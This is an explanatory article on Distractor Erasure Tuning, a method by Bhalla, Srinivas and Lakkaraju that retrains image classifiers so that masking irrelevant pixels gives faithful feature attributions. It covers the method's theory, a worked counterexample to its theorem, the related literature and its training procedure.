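# Distractor Erasure Tuning: Himabindu Lakkaraju's work on faithful feature attributions

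## Why feature attributions can mislead, and what Lakkaraju and her co-authors proposed

Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. Usha Bhalla, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju of Harvard University introduced it in *Verifiable Feature Attributions* (2023) and presented the final version the same year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. DiET is a feature attribution method, which means it identifies the parts of an input that mattered to a model's output. Unlike most such methods, it retrains the model so that erasing the irrelevant parts of an image no longer affects the output. A fairly simple search can then find the parts that matter.

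An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, consists of 150,528 numbers, which a neural network combines using millions of weights learned from labelled examples. People call such a model a black box because nobody writes its rule for telling cows from camels or can read one off the weights afterwards. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a short profile, Lakkaraju asks how a human decision-maker could turn the model's output into a decision they can stand behind.

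A feature attribution for an image is usually a heat map that highlights the important regions. DiET instead produces a mask, which marks each pixel or patch with a one to keep it or a zero to erase it. Either kind of attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, whether or not it looks convincing to people. A heat map that neatly outlines a camel looks convincing, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the sand.

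### Erasing and differentiating

The most direct way to make an attribution is to erase part of the input and measure how much the prediction changes. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trace this approach to Occlusion, a 2014 method that covers parts of a picture with grey squares. Covering one patch at a time misses features that work together. If either of a camel's two humps is enough for the classifier to recognise it, covering one doesn't change the prediction, so both are rated unimportant. Methods such as SHAP therefore measure what each feature adds to many subsets of the others and average the results.

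The alternative to erasing features is to use gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all pixels, whereas erasing needs at least one run of the model per feature.

But a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an input, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Take a toy model with one input, x, whose score equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 5 the gradient is 0, so the input looks unimportant, yet setting x to 0 drops the score from 1 to 0. A refinement called Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance. From 0 to 5 the average is 1/5, and 5 times 1/5 is 1, which matches the drop in score.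 However, someone has to choose the baseline. For pictures it is often a black image, which amounts to erasing everything, so the method still requires a decision about what to put in place of the missing pixels.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They cite an earlier study, co-authored by Lakkaraju, that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Either some of the methods are wrong about the model or they measure different things, and a user can't tell which from a single heat map.

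### The painted sky

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju use a classifier for cows and camels to explain the trouble with erasure. Suppose an attribution for a camel photograph marks the hump and the sand as important and the sky as irrelevant. Marking the sand could be correct, because the classifier may well use it if the camels in the training pictures mostly stand on sand. The obvious check is to paint the sky a uniform grey and run the classifier again. If the sky was irrelevant, the answer should still be "camel".

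Replacing the sky in a picture with a flat grey slab may not show whether the sky mattered to the network's prediction. No training picture had such a slab, and a network's behaviour is unpredictable on inputs unlike its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution. If the prediction flips, the cause could be the missing sky or the added grey, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. One could fill the sky with something realistic instead, but Bhalla and colleagues consider that extremely tricky because the right filler depends on both the dataset and the model.

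Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) had already measured how large the effect can get in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, which correctly classified 76.68% of test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and about 63 of the 76 lost percentage points came from the original network's unfamiliarity with speckled pictures. Painting over one region of the camel picture is a milder change than random speckle, so the effect there would be in the same direction but not the same size.

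Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), erases the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both training and test images, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. A better ranking should produce a larger fall. Three basic methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did no better than a random ranking on any of three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better than random.

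Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attributions come from one network and the accuracy figures from another. That is acceptable for evaluating attribution methods overall, but it is not much use to someone who wants to know whether a particular heat map from their own classifier is right.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, went after gradients with a dataset of their own design, BlockMNIST, for which they knew the correct attribution. Each picture stacks two blocks in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which fixes the class, and the other holds a patch of lines with no information about the class. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the line patch left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks clearly did not depend on it. Yet the gradients lit up both blocks. (Erasure gave the right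 answer here, probably because black is the ordinary background in pictures of this kind.)

When the digit always sat at the top, the problem went away. Shah and colleagues conclude that gradients leak, meaning that the gradient for one picture also marks the places where the digit sits in other pictures. The results were worse on two sets of real photographs. When the researchers kept fewer than 40% of the pixels and retrained, the pixels with the largest gradients in ordinary networks were less informative than those with the smallest.

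Some of their networks had gone through adversarial training, in which small changes chosen to fool the network are added to the training pictures. The gradients of those networks marked the digit and ignored the lines. This finding points towards DiET, because changing the network improved the explanation while the formula stayed the same.

### Two camps

Researchers who want faithful explanations disagree about where to start. Some compute post hoc explanations for finished models that were not designed to be explained. Others build inherently interpretable models, whose restricted structure lets people see how they work. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) consider both approaches fairly before rejecting them.

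The best argument for post hoc explanation is that it can be applied to models that already exist. Most insurers and lenders lack the staff to design a custom interpretable network. They can use a decision tree or an off-the-shelf network, and only the network will be competitive. A post hoc method that works on almost any network is useful to them now and will also work on next year's networks. Even an unreliable explanation can be useful if it is checked afterward. In drug discovery, for example, a highlighted stretch of a genome is only a hypothesis for the laboratory to test.

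The other camp, whose standard case the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made in 2019, replies that convenience doesn't matter if nobody can tell a true explanation from a false one. In a small decision tree, the path from root to leaf is both the computation and the explanation, so the explanation can't misrepresent the computation. When a decision can ruin someone's life, that guarantee seems worth some inconvenience. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

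In 2023, Bhalla and her co-authors took the more common view that interpretable models often predict worse. The gap has since narrowed, at least for text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similarly sized open models, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

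### Changing the model

DiET borrows from both approaches. Bhalla and colleagues choose a plain filler for erased pixels in advance, such as a uniform colour near the dataset's average, and change the classifier until that filler no longer disrupts its predictions. Keeping the classifier fixed and looking for the ideal distribution of filler values would instead mean searching over every possible distribution of pictures. Starting from a copy of the original model, the procedure alternates between looking for a small mask for each training picture and training the copy to give nearly the same output on the masked picture as on the full one, while keeping its outputs close to the original model's. After enough rounds, the tuned model has been trained to handle filled-in regions, such as a sky painted grey. If painting over a region still flips the prediction, that region probably mattered.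 The method keeps the original architecture, so nobody has to replace a standard network with a restricted one.

The explanation describes the tuned model, and it applies to the original only to the extent that the two work alike. Matching outputs are good evidence that they do, but not proof, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways. Replacing the original with the tuned model avoids this problem, but that doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision the original has already made.

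Language models can also be trained on inputs with parts erased. Steerling-8B, for example, trains from the start on text with some words masked out, so a missing word is an ordinary input for it.

Bhalla and Srinivas are equal first authors of the DiET paper, and Lakkaraju is the last author, a position that machine learning papers usually give to the senior researcher. The method is theirs at least as much as hers. The July 2023 version called it Verifiability Tuning, or VerT, and presented it as a way to get attributions that a user could verify. The NeurIPS version, *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, renamed it Distractor Erasure Tuning and described the tuned model as robust to the erasure of distractors, the parts of a picture that carry no information about the label. It also changed the formal definitions of the distractor and its counterpart, the signal, but the training procedure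 stayed much the same. The later name seems better, because the training aims at robustness to erasure, and "verifiable" suggests more than that.

### Lakkaraju's position in the dispute

Lakkaraju gives her wider view in the 2024 position paper, where she, Andreas Madsen, Siva Reddy and Sarath Chandar write of inherent interpretability and post hoc explanation that "neither paradigm has been fruitful". They object that inherent interpretability often restricts only part of a model. Attention weights, for instance, look like a readable score for each word in a sentence, but in older language models the network underneath has already mixed the words together before the weights apply. They fault the post hoc paradigm for its record, since researchers keep proposing explanation methods and others keep debunking them.

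They outline three possible solutions. In the first, "learn-to-faithfully-explain", developers optimise the model until an explanation method becomes faithful for it. They cite DiET, under its July 2023 title, as an example. The second is to train a model so that anyone can measure how faithful an explanation of it is, and then search for the explanation that scores best. In the third, the model writes its own explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do. They consider this dangerous because such explanations can be very convincing and there was little evidence that they were faithful.

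DiET is near the border between the first two routes because it also makes erasure a fair test by training on erased inputs. The citation is not an independent endorsement, because Lakkaraju is an author of both papers. It also comes with a warning that developers who take the first route must state the training objective correctly and ensure that whatever makes the explanations faithful also holds for data unlike the training set.

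In 2025 Lakkaraju and Bhalla returned to attribution in a survey-like position paper they wrote with Zhang and others. The paper does not cite DiET, and it describes feature attribution as explaining a model without changing its parameters, which would exclude the tuning part of DiET. It also lists evaluation among the unsolved problems, since an attribution can score well on one measure and badly on another.

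## Deciding what a correct attribution is: signal, distractor and the theorem

Judging whether an attribution is correct requires a standard to compare it with. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, therefore define two masks. The first is the mask an ideal erasure search would return for a given model. The second depends only on the dataset, and they treat it as the correct answer. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which the two masks are the same.

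### The smallest mask that preserves the output

Let x be a picture, m a mask and q the filler. The masked picture is

$$x_s(m,q) = m \odot x + (1-m) \odot q$$

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. With a two-pixel picture (5, 7), a mask (1, 0) and a filler of 3s, the result is (5, 3). The filler comes from a replacement distribution Q, which doesn't depend on the picture or its label. Q can be as simple as one fixed colour.

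The attribution for a model f, which they call an (ε, Q)-feature attribution or QFA, is

$$m(f,x,Q) = \arg\min_{m'} \|m'\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\, \|f(x_s(m',q)) - f(x)\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here f(x) is the model's list of class probabilities, ‖m′‖₀ counts the pixels that the mask keeps, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in probability over all classes. So QFA keeps as few pixels as possible while the output moves by at most ε on average. Depending on ε, the mask can leave out pixels that the classifier uses. Suppose erasing the sand takes a classifier from 99% camel and 1% cow to 97% and 3%. The distance is 0.04, so the mask can leave out the sand if ε is 0.05.

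The mask also depends on Q. A filler that confuses the model makes masks larger, because erasing even a few pixels changes the output. The models that suit a given Q form the Q-robust class, and every model f in it satisfies

$$Q = \arg\min_{Q'} \mathbb{E}_x \|m(f,x,Q')\|_0$$

In words, Q gives smaller QFA masks, averaged over the pictures, than any other replacement distribution. The idea is that such a model tolerates losing the sky but not the camel, whereas ordinary robustness means tolerating small changes to every pixel. But the formula only favors small masks and has no term that distinguishes the camel from the sky.

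### What counts as signal

The correct answer comes from splitting each picture into a signal and a distractor. A mask m(x) does this if it meets three conditions:

1. $p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x \odot m(x))$. The kept part predicts the label y as well as the whole picture does.
2. $p(y \mid x \odot (1-m(x))) = p(y)$. The erased part predicts nothing. Someone who saw only that part could do no better than quote how common each class is.
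3. m(x) is the sparsest mask that meets conditions 1 and 2, meaning the one that keeps the fewest pixels.

A spurious clue counts as signal. If most camels in the dataset stand on sand and most cows on grass, then sand predicts the label, and condition 2 excludes it from the distractor. A mask that covers only the camel is therefore wrong, because it leaves out the sand. If someone added enough pictures of camels on grass and cows on sand to the dataset, the same sand in the same photograph would become distractor. This definition suits a user who is looking for shortcuts in the data, but not one who wants to learn what distinguishes a camel from a cow.

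The three conditions define a correct attribution using only the data, without reference to a model. If a classifier ignores the sand, its faithful mask leaves the sand out and therefore disagrees with the ground truth. Correct and faithful attributions coincide only when the model uses all the predictive information in the data.

A mask that keeps every pixel always meets conditions 1 and 2, and sometimes it is the only mask that does. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, a companion paper by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), gives two such cases. In plain MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the whole digit is informative and the background is blank, so there is nothing to discard. In datasets with many varied classes, the background usually reveals something about the class as well. ImageNet, with its thousand classes, is probably one of these. Bhalla and colleagues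 conceded in the July 2023 version of their paper that neither their method nor any other feature attribution is applicable when the entire input is signal.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

According to Theorem 1, QFA recovers the ground-truth masks if three conditions hold. First, the model must be Bayes-optimal, meaning it outputs the true probability of each label given the picture. A weaker model might fail to use part of the signal, and QFA would then leave that part out. Second, the model must be Q-robust for the same Q that fills the erased pixels. Third, the dataset must have a non-redundant signal, meaning that the sparsest mask that meets condition 1 alone is also the sparsest mask that meets conditions 1 and 2 together. The proof also sets ε to zero, which the theorem's wording leaves out.

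"Provably faithful" applies only to this ideal case. The true label probabilities for photographs are unknown, so nobody can check whether a network is Bayes-optimal. Bhalla and colleagues expect a highly accurate model to be close enough to Bayes-optimal to recover the masks approximately, which is reasonable but not part of the theorem. There is also no proof that DiET's training procedure produces a Q-robust model.

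The proof starts with an ideal filler, which is the distractor regions of other pictures in the dataset. If the sky in a camel photograph is replaced with the sky from a cow photograph, the result is still an ordinary photograph, so a Bayes-optimal model outputs the true label probabilities for it. The borrowed sky carries no information about the label, so those probabilities depend only on the pixels that the mask kept. With ε at zero, QFA therefore selects the sparsest mask that meets condition 1, and non-redundancy ensures that this is the ground-truth mask.

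Bhalla and colleagues then consider all other fillers, such as flat grey. If a Bayes-optimal model is Q-robust for grey, then grey gives the smallest masks of any filler, by definition. The ideal filler would give the ground-truth masks for this model, by the argument just made. They conclude that the grey masks are the ground-truth masks too. But this also requires that no filler can produce masks smaller than the correct ones, which the proof doesn't establish.

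A corollary gives the formal case against running an erasure method on an untuned classifier. If a model is not Q-robust, some other filler gives sparser masks than Q does, so by the paper's argument, QFA with Q fails to recover the ground truth.

### Two pixels that copy the label

Non-redundancy is the condition that real pictures are most likely to violate. Suppose two pixels each encode the label, with 1 for cow and 2 for camel, and erased pixels become 0. Keeping only the first pixel meets condition 1 but violates condition 2, because the erased pixel's original value still reveals the label. The definition therefore puts both pixels in the signal.

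Suppose a model uses whichever of the two pixels survives and outputs 50% for each class if neither does. One pixel is enough to preserve its output, so QFA keeps either one and erases the other. The mask overlaps the ground truth by one pixel, and their combined area is two pixels. The intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap divided by the combined area, is therefore 0.5 instead of a perfect 1, even though neither the model nor the search has made a mistake.

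The same happens with the camel when either hump is enough for the classifier. Photographs contain a lot of this repetition, which is why the networks that Hooker and colleagues retrained kept most of their accuracy with only a tenth of the pixels. A user should therefore expect QFA to return only part of the signal in a photograph, and a region outside the mask may be just as informative as one inside it.

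### Two pixels that differ

Bayes optimality determines a model's outputs only on real pictures. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the best possible classifier is limited in this way, writing that "its behaviour is undefined" away from the data, and they introduce a perturbed data distribution to define it there. The proof of Theorem 1 has the same restriction but doesn't use such a distribution, even though a picture with grey patches is seldom a real picture. The following counterexample is not from the paper, but you can check it by hand.

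A picture has three pixels. Pixels 1 and 2 each take the value 1 or 2 at random, and the label is "same" or "differ" depending on whether they match. Pixel 3 is noise and is also 1 or 2. Erased pixels become 0. If the same mask must be used for every picture, the ground truth is pixels 1 and 2, since together they determine the label and neither does so alone. The signal is non-redundant because no smaller mask meets condition 1.

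Suppose a model is perfect on real pictures. On pictures containing a 0, it outputs "differ" if pixel 1 is the only pixel not erased, and "same" otherwise. For a "same" picture, QFA can erase everything without changing the output. For a "differ" picture, it has to keep something, and pixel 1 is enough. So QFA returns either an empty mask or pixel 1, and never the true pair.

This model is also Q-robust. Its masks average half a pixel, and no choice of filler can lower that average. When the mask is empty, the model's input is only filler, so its output can match at most one of the two labels. The pictures with the other label, which make up half the set, each need at least one pixel. The model therefore meets every condition of the theorem, but the theorem's conclusion is false for it.

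If masks may vary from picture to picture, as the notation m(x) suggests, the non-redundancy condition fails instead. Masks that are empty for every "same" picture and contain only pixel 1 for every "differ" picture meet condition 1, because the shape of the mask reveals the label. They violate condition 2, because the shape of the erased part reveals it too. The sparsest masks for condition 1 alone are therefore not the ground-truth masks, and the theorem doesn't apply.

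Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, had already studied this trick in systems that train a selector, which chooses the pixels, together with a predictor, which sees only the chosen ones. They proved that if the picture fully determines the label and there are no more classes than pixels, the best solution keeps at most one pixel per picture. One such system classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, whose position encoded the digit. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, later formally defined the effect. The July 2023 version of the DiET paper, but not the final one, required the ground-truth mask to be independent of the label, which rules out such codes in the ground truth. Under the July definition, the three-pixel example directly contradicts the theorem.

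The problem arises even without unreal pictures. If the filler is all 1s, every masked picture is a real one. Any perfect model outputs "same" for the filler alone, so an empty mask is enough for every "same" picture. If pixels 1 and 2 are (1, 2) or (2, 1), keeping only the 2 preserves "differ". The masks therefore average half a pixel again. A filler of 2s does equally well, so the definition of Q-robustness has to allow ties. Otherwise no perfect model would qualify, and the theorem would be vacuous for this dataset.

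The corollary also fails. A counterexample is a perfect model that ignores pixel 3 and outputs 50% for each label whenever pixel 1 or 2 is 0. With 0 as the filler, QFA returns the true pair for every picture. But these masks contain two pixels on average, and switching to a filler of 1s would cut the average to half a pixel, so the model is not Q-robust for 0 even though its masks are correct. The model with the wrong masks still meets the definition.

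One way to fix this example is to require the model to output the true label probabilities given whichever pixels remain, as the 50% model does. Jethani and colleagues approximate this in their evaluation method by training a model on randomly masked inputs. Bhalla and colleagues chose not to train that way because they thought preparing a model for so many masks lowers its accuracy too much.

A toy model designed to fail is not evidence that tuned networks fail in the same way. DiET starts from an ordinary classifier and stays close to it on full images, which may discourage the more contrived solutions. Whether it does has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be determined from the theorem.

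### A feature that helps only in combination

A feature that carries no information about the label by itself can still help predict it, although Bhalla and colleagues claim in their introduction that such a feature "cannot be used to predict the label". Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. The label is 1 or −1, feature x1 is the label plus some noise, and feature x2 is the noise alone. If the label is 1 and the noise is 3, then x1 is 4 and x2 is 3, and subtracting x2 from x1 gives the label. The best predictor therefore gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1, even though x2 alone doesn't help predict the label. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable.

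The formal definition contradicts the introduction here. Since x1 predicts the label less well without x2, condition 1 keeps x2 in the signal. The introduction is too loose, and the theorem uses the formal definition.

Wilming and colleagues belong to Stefan Haufe's research group in Berlin, which counts highlighting x2 as an error. The group holds that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label, a criterion that goes back to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). In the 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues worked out what popular methods do when the noise in x1 and the noise in x2 are merely correlated. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, all give credit to x2. The credit can be large. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, two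 of the settings they use, the best predictor puts slightly more weight on x2 than on x1. Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gives x2 exactly zero. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same two-feature case and, as its title suggests, treats credit to x2 as a false positive.

Methods that credit x2 do better on erasure tests, because removing x2 makes the predictions worse. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, extend this criticism to ROAR, the retraining test. The same criticism applies equally to QFA, an erasure method that has to keep x2 to preserve the output.

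They worry about how people will interpret the result. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so a good model uses age to interpret the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age is a risk factor. Similarly, a hiring model that puts weight on an applicant's sex may be basing its decisions on sex, or it may be subtracting sex-related variation from another feature. In photographs, the suppressor could be the lighting or an object that hides part of an animal.

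Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" x2 at all. If the real-world noise rises, x1 and x2 rise together and the subtraction cancels the change, so the output doesn't move. Erasure overwrites x2 in the data but leaves x1 alone, so the output does move. Both observations are correct, but they are relevant to different questions about the model.

The group's criterion also has a serious weakness. In the three-pixel example, neither pixel 1 nor pixel 2 is associated with the label by itself, so the criterion would rule out highlighting either, even though the pair determines the label completely. Wilming and colleagues list the one-feature-at-a-time definition among the limitations of their work. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further and call such measures insufficient, because features can create information by interacting.

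Martin and Haufe's alternative starts from a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. In their simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. The expected reading is 129 for both a healthy patient who ate 110 units and a diabetic who ate 10. Knowing what the patient ate therefore helps a doctor interpret the reading, even though breakfast has no connection with the disease. Ordinary Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, make a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version considers features together but treats the other features as if an experimenter had set them, and it gives breakfast no importance. This requires a diagram of what causes what. A doctor can draw one for a blood test, but nobody has one for the pixels of a photograph.

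Lakkaraju's own papers don't agree about x2. Srinivas and colleagues define the split by condition 2 and sparsity alone, without requiring the kept part to predict as well as the whole picture. If one mask has to serve for every input, the definitions compare as follows:

| Example | DiET's three conditions | Companion paper's definition | Associated with the label on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels copy the label | both | both | both |
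| Label is whether two pixels differ | both | either one | neither |
| x1 is label plus noise, x2 is the noise | both | x1 only | x1 only |

DiET's conditions are the only ones of the three that always keep everything the best predictor needs. This makes them the right choice for a user who wants to know what a classifier's output depends on, and for that purpose x2 belongs in the mask. However, a highlighted region is not necessarily a sign of the label. For example, a mask for a photo of a camel at dusk might include a patch of sky because the classifier uses the sky to correct for the light on the animal's coat, even if the dataset contains just as many cows at dusk.

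Other attribution methods can highlight irrelevant regions simply because they stand out visually. The experiments in *Feature salience* (2026) used pictures with translucent watermarks that went with one class, pictures with watermarks that appeared regardless of class, and pictures without watermarks. The attributions resembled the output of edge detectors, and the watermarks received much less importance when smaller numbers encoded brighter pixels. The attributions depended more on how strongly a watermark stood out than on whether the network had learned to associate it with a class.

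## Running the method: the losses, the loop and the choices at each step

DiET is designed to turn an ordinary classifier into a Q-robust model, which Theorem 1 assumes. It retrains a copy of the classifier, so it needs the classifier's weights and training images. Access to an online service that returns only predictions is not enough. DiET doesn't need labels, because the copy is trained on the original model's outputs. If the original classifies a camel as a cow, the copy should do the same, because the aim is to explain the original rather than improve on it.

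### The two losses

QFA, the smallest mask that keeps the output within ε, is hard to compute directly. The number of kept pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient, and there are far too many masks to try them all. Bhalla and colleagues make two changes. They let mask entries take fractional values during the search and add them up instead of counting them, and they replace the fixed limit ε with a penalty. This gives the mask loss:

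$$\mathcal{L}_{QFA} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \|m(x)\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s(m,q))\|_1 \right]$$

Here f_v is the tuned model and x_s is the masked picture. The first term is the size of the mask, and the second is how much the output changes when the filler replaces the rest of the picture. λ₁ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A pixel with a mask value of 0.5 is an even blend of its own colour and the filler.

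The second loss trains the model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{train} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\, \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_s(m(x),q))\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1 \right]$$

Its first term is the same change in output as before, but now the masks stay fixed and the weights of f_v change. A useless model that outputs 50% cow for every picture would minimise this term, because erasing parts of a picture would never change its output. The second term rules that out by penalising differences from the original model, f_b, on full pictures. It leaves out masked pictures because the tuned model has to differ from the original there, since DiET is meant to fix the original's erratic response to grey patches.

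### The loop

Finding good masks requires a tuned model, and tuning the model requires good masks. DiET starts with neither and alternates:

1. Copy the original model and give every training picture its own mask, with all entries set to one.
2. Hold the copy fixed and adjust the masks by gradient descent until the mask loss stops falling.
3. Round the masks to zeros and ones, at the sparsity set for this round. Sparsity here is the share of the picture to erase.
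4. Hold the masks fixed and retrain the copy until the training loss stops falling.
5. Return to step 2 with a higher sparsity. After the last round, output the tuned model and the masks.

The paper's pseudocode adds the gradient in steps 2 and 4. Following it as written would increase both losses, so an implementation needs to subtract the gradient instead.

Rounding matters because a patch with a mask value of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its contrast, which the copy could learn to amplify. But sudden rounding makes the optimisation unstable, so Bhalla and colleagues borrow a technique from network pruning, in which engineers remove a few weights at a time and retrain in between.

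The pseudocode applies one sparsity value per round to every picture. On a literal reading, a close-up of a camel and a picture of a distant one get masks of the same size, whereas QFA lets the size vary. The schedule would then determine how much each mask keeps, leaving the losses to determine only which parts. That makes the final sparsity one of the most important settings. Bhalla and colleagues refer readers to their code for the full list of hyperparameters.

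They also write that using Q as the filler throughout "ensures" that Q is the best replacement distribution for the tuned model. This claim is too strong because no step of the loop compares Q with another filler.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the two classes are camel and cow, both weights are 1, and the mask term is the fraction of the picture kept. The outputs below are invented, and each gives the probability of camel first.

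| Part kept | Original model's output | Mask loss | Tuned model's output | Mask loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | (0.88, 0.12) | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
| Half | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | (0.86, 0.14) | 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.54 |
| Nothing | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | (0.3, 0.7) | 0 + 1.16 = 1.16 |

With the original model, the full mask has the lowest loss, so the search alone would leave the picture intact. But if the rounding schedule calls for half the picture in the first round, the copy trains on the half mask despite its higher loss. The training loss for this picture starts at 0.6, all from the effect of erasure. Tuning lowers it to 0.08, with 0.04 from erasure and 0.04 from the small drift away from the original model's 90%. After that, the half mask has the lowest mask loss by a wide margin.

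### Scaling the mask term

The printed formula adds up the mask entries without dividing by their number, and Bhalla and colleagues report setting both weights to 1. Together, these choices would ruin the search, because the best mask would never keep more than two patches, whatever the picture showed. The output term can never exceed 2, because each list of probabilities adds up to 1. Erasing everything therefore gives a total loss of at most 2, while keeping three or more patches gives a loss of at least 3.

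The paper doesn't say how the code scales this term, but the learning rate makes it much more plausible that the code averages the loss over the patches than that it sums over them. Bhalla and colleagues update the masks in batches of 128 with a learning rate of 300, which is far higher than usual. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels divided into 8-pixel squares has 784 patches. If the code averages the loss over the batch but sums it over the patches, the size term lowers every entry by 300/128, or about 2.3, in one step, which would take a mask of ones past zero immediately. If the code averages over the patches as well, each step lowers an entry by about 0.003, and an entry that starts at one takes some 330 steps to reach zero.

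Even with that scaling, a weight of 1 still allows large changes in the output. Suppose the model gives "camel" a probability of 90% for the full picture and 45% for a blank one. The output changes by 0.9, so the empty mask has a loss of 0.9, lower than the full mask's 1.0, even though the predicted class has changed. A user who needs a particular ε should raise λ₁ or measure the change in output for each finished mask.

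### Filler, patch size and hardware

During training, Q supplies one uniform colour for each masked picture, drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on the dataset's average colour. For evaluation, Bhalla and colleagues use the average colour itself, so that the masked pictures are as normal as possible for the original models in the comparison. They also tuned models with four settings for the spread of the random colours, from a hundredth of the dataset's own spread to twice the dataset's spread, and got similar results. However, they ran this check on only one dataset and used only flat colours around the same average, so it provides little evidence about blurred or realistic fillers.

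*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a network that learns to output a mask along with its prediction, and gives three other ways to replace the erased features. The first uses a fixed baseline, much like DiET's flat colour. The second draws random values that fit the features the mask keeps. The third is an adversarial search for the values that disturb the prediction most, within a set distance of the original picture. If the prediction holds under the adversarial search, the mask has a stronger guarantee, but only for changes within that distance, which may be much smaller than the change from removing the feature.

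The patch size is a compromise between precision and legibility, since smaller patches allow more possible masks but larger ones produce shapes that people find easier to read. Bhalla and colleagues compared several sizes by erasing the lowest-ranked parts of each picture and measuring how well the model still performed. Shrinking the mask by a factor of 8 worked best, and larger factors led to masks that cut off informative pixels. A mask can't outline anything more finely than its patches, which matters to a radiologist looking for a spot a few pixels wide.

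Adam, a standard optimiser, updates the model with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 128. The original models in the experiments were ResNet-18s, which are small by current standards, and each experiment ran on one A100 graphics processor.

Retraining on a large dataset would take much longer, so Bhalla and colleagues tried tuning on less data. They used Hard MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds with smaller decoy digits and patches of noise. They tuned one copy of the model on the 8,835 pictures it had originally learned from and another on 1,500 separate pictures without labels, then tested both on 8,500 others. With 90% of the pixels erased, the first copy scored 0.977 and the second 0.962. At 95% the scores were 0.966 and 0.937, and at 98% they fell to 0.738 and 0.691. On this dataset, tuning with about a sixth as many pictures worked nearly as well. Photographs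 with more varied content may need a larger share.

### Masks for new pictures

The loop returns masks only for the pictures it processes, but most users will want to explain new ones. The natural way to get a mask for a new picture is to freeze the tuned model and minimise the mask loss for that picture alone. Bhalla and colleagues mention that the loss allows this once the model is known. If the scaling estimate above is right, each new picture takes hundreds of passes through the network.

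The paper doesn't explain how the masks for its test pictures were obtained. They may have come from a frozen model, or from running the whole loop on the test pictures, which is possible because the loop needs no labels. In the second case, the model would have been tuned on the same pictures used to test it, so its scores would be a poorer guide to how it handles new ones. It is also unclear whether a new mask should go through the full rounding schedule or be rounded once at the end. Anyone who applies DiET to new pictures should decide both points first and report the choices along with the masks.

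### Masks that encode the answer

The main risk in DiET is that the model and the masks adapt to each other. If the tuned model learns to recognise the shape of the mask, it can predict the class from that shape without using the pixels inside.

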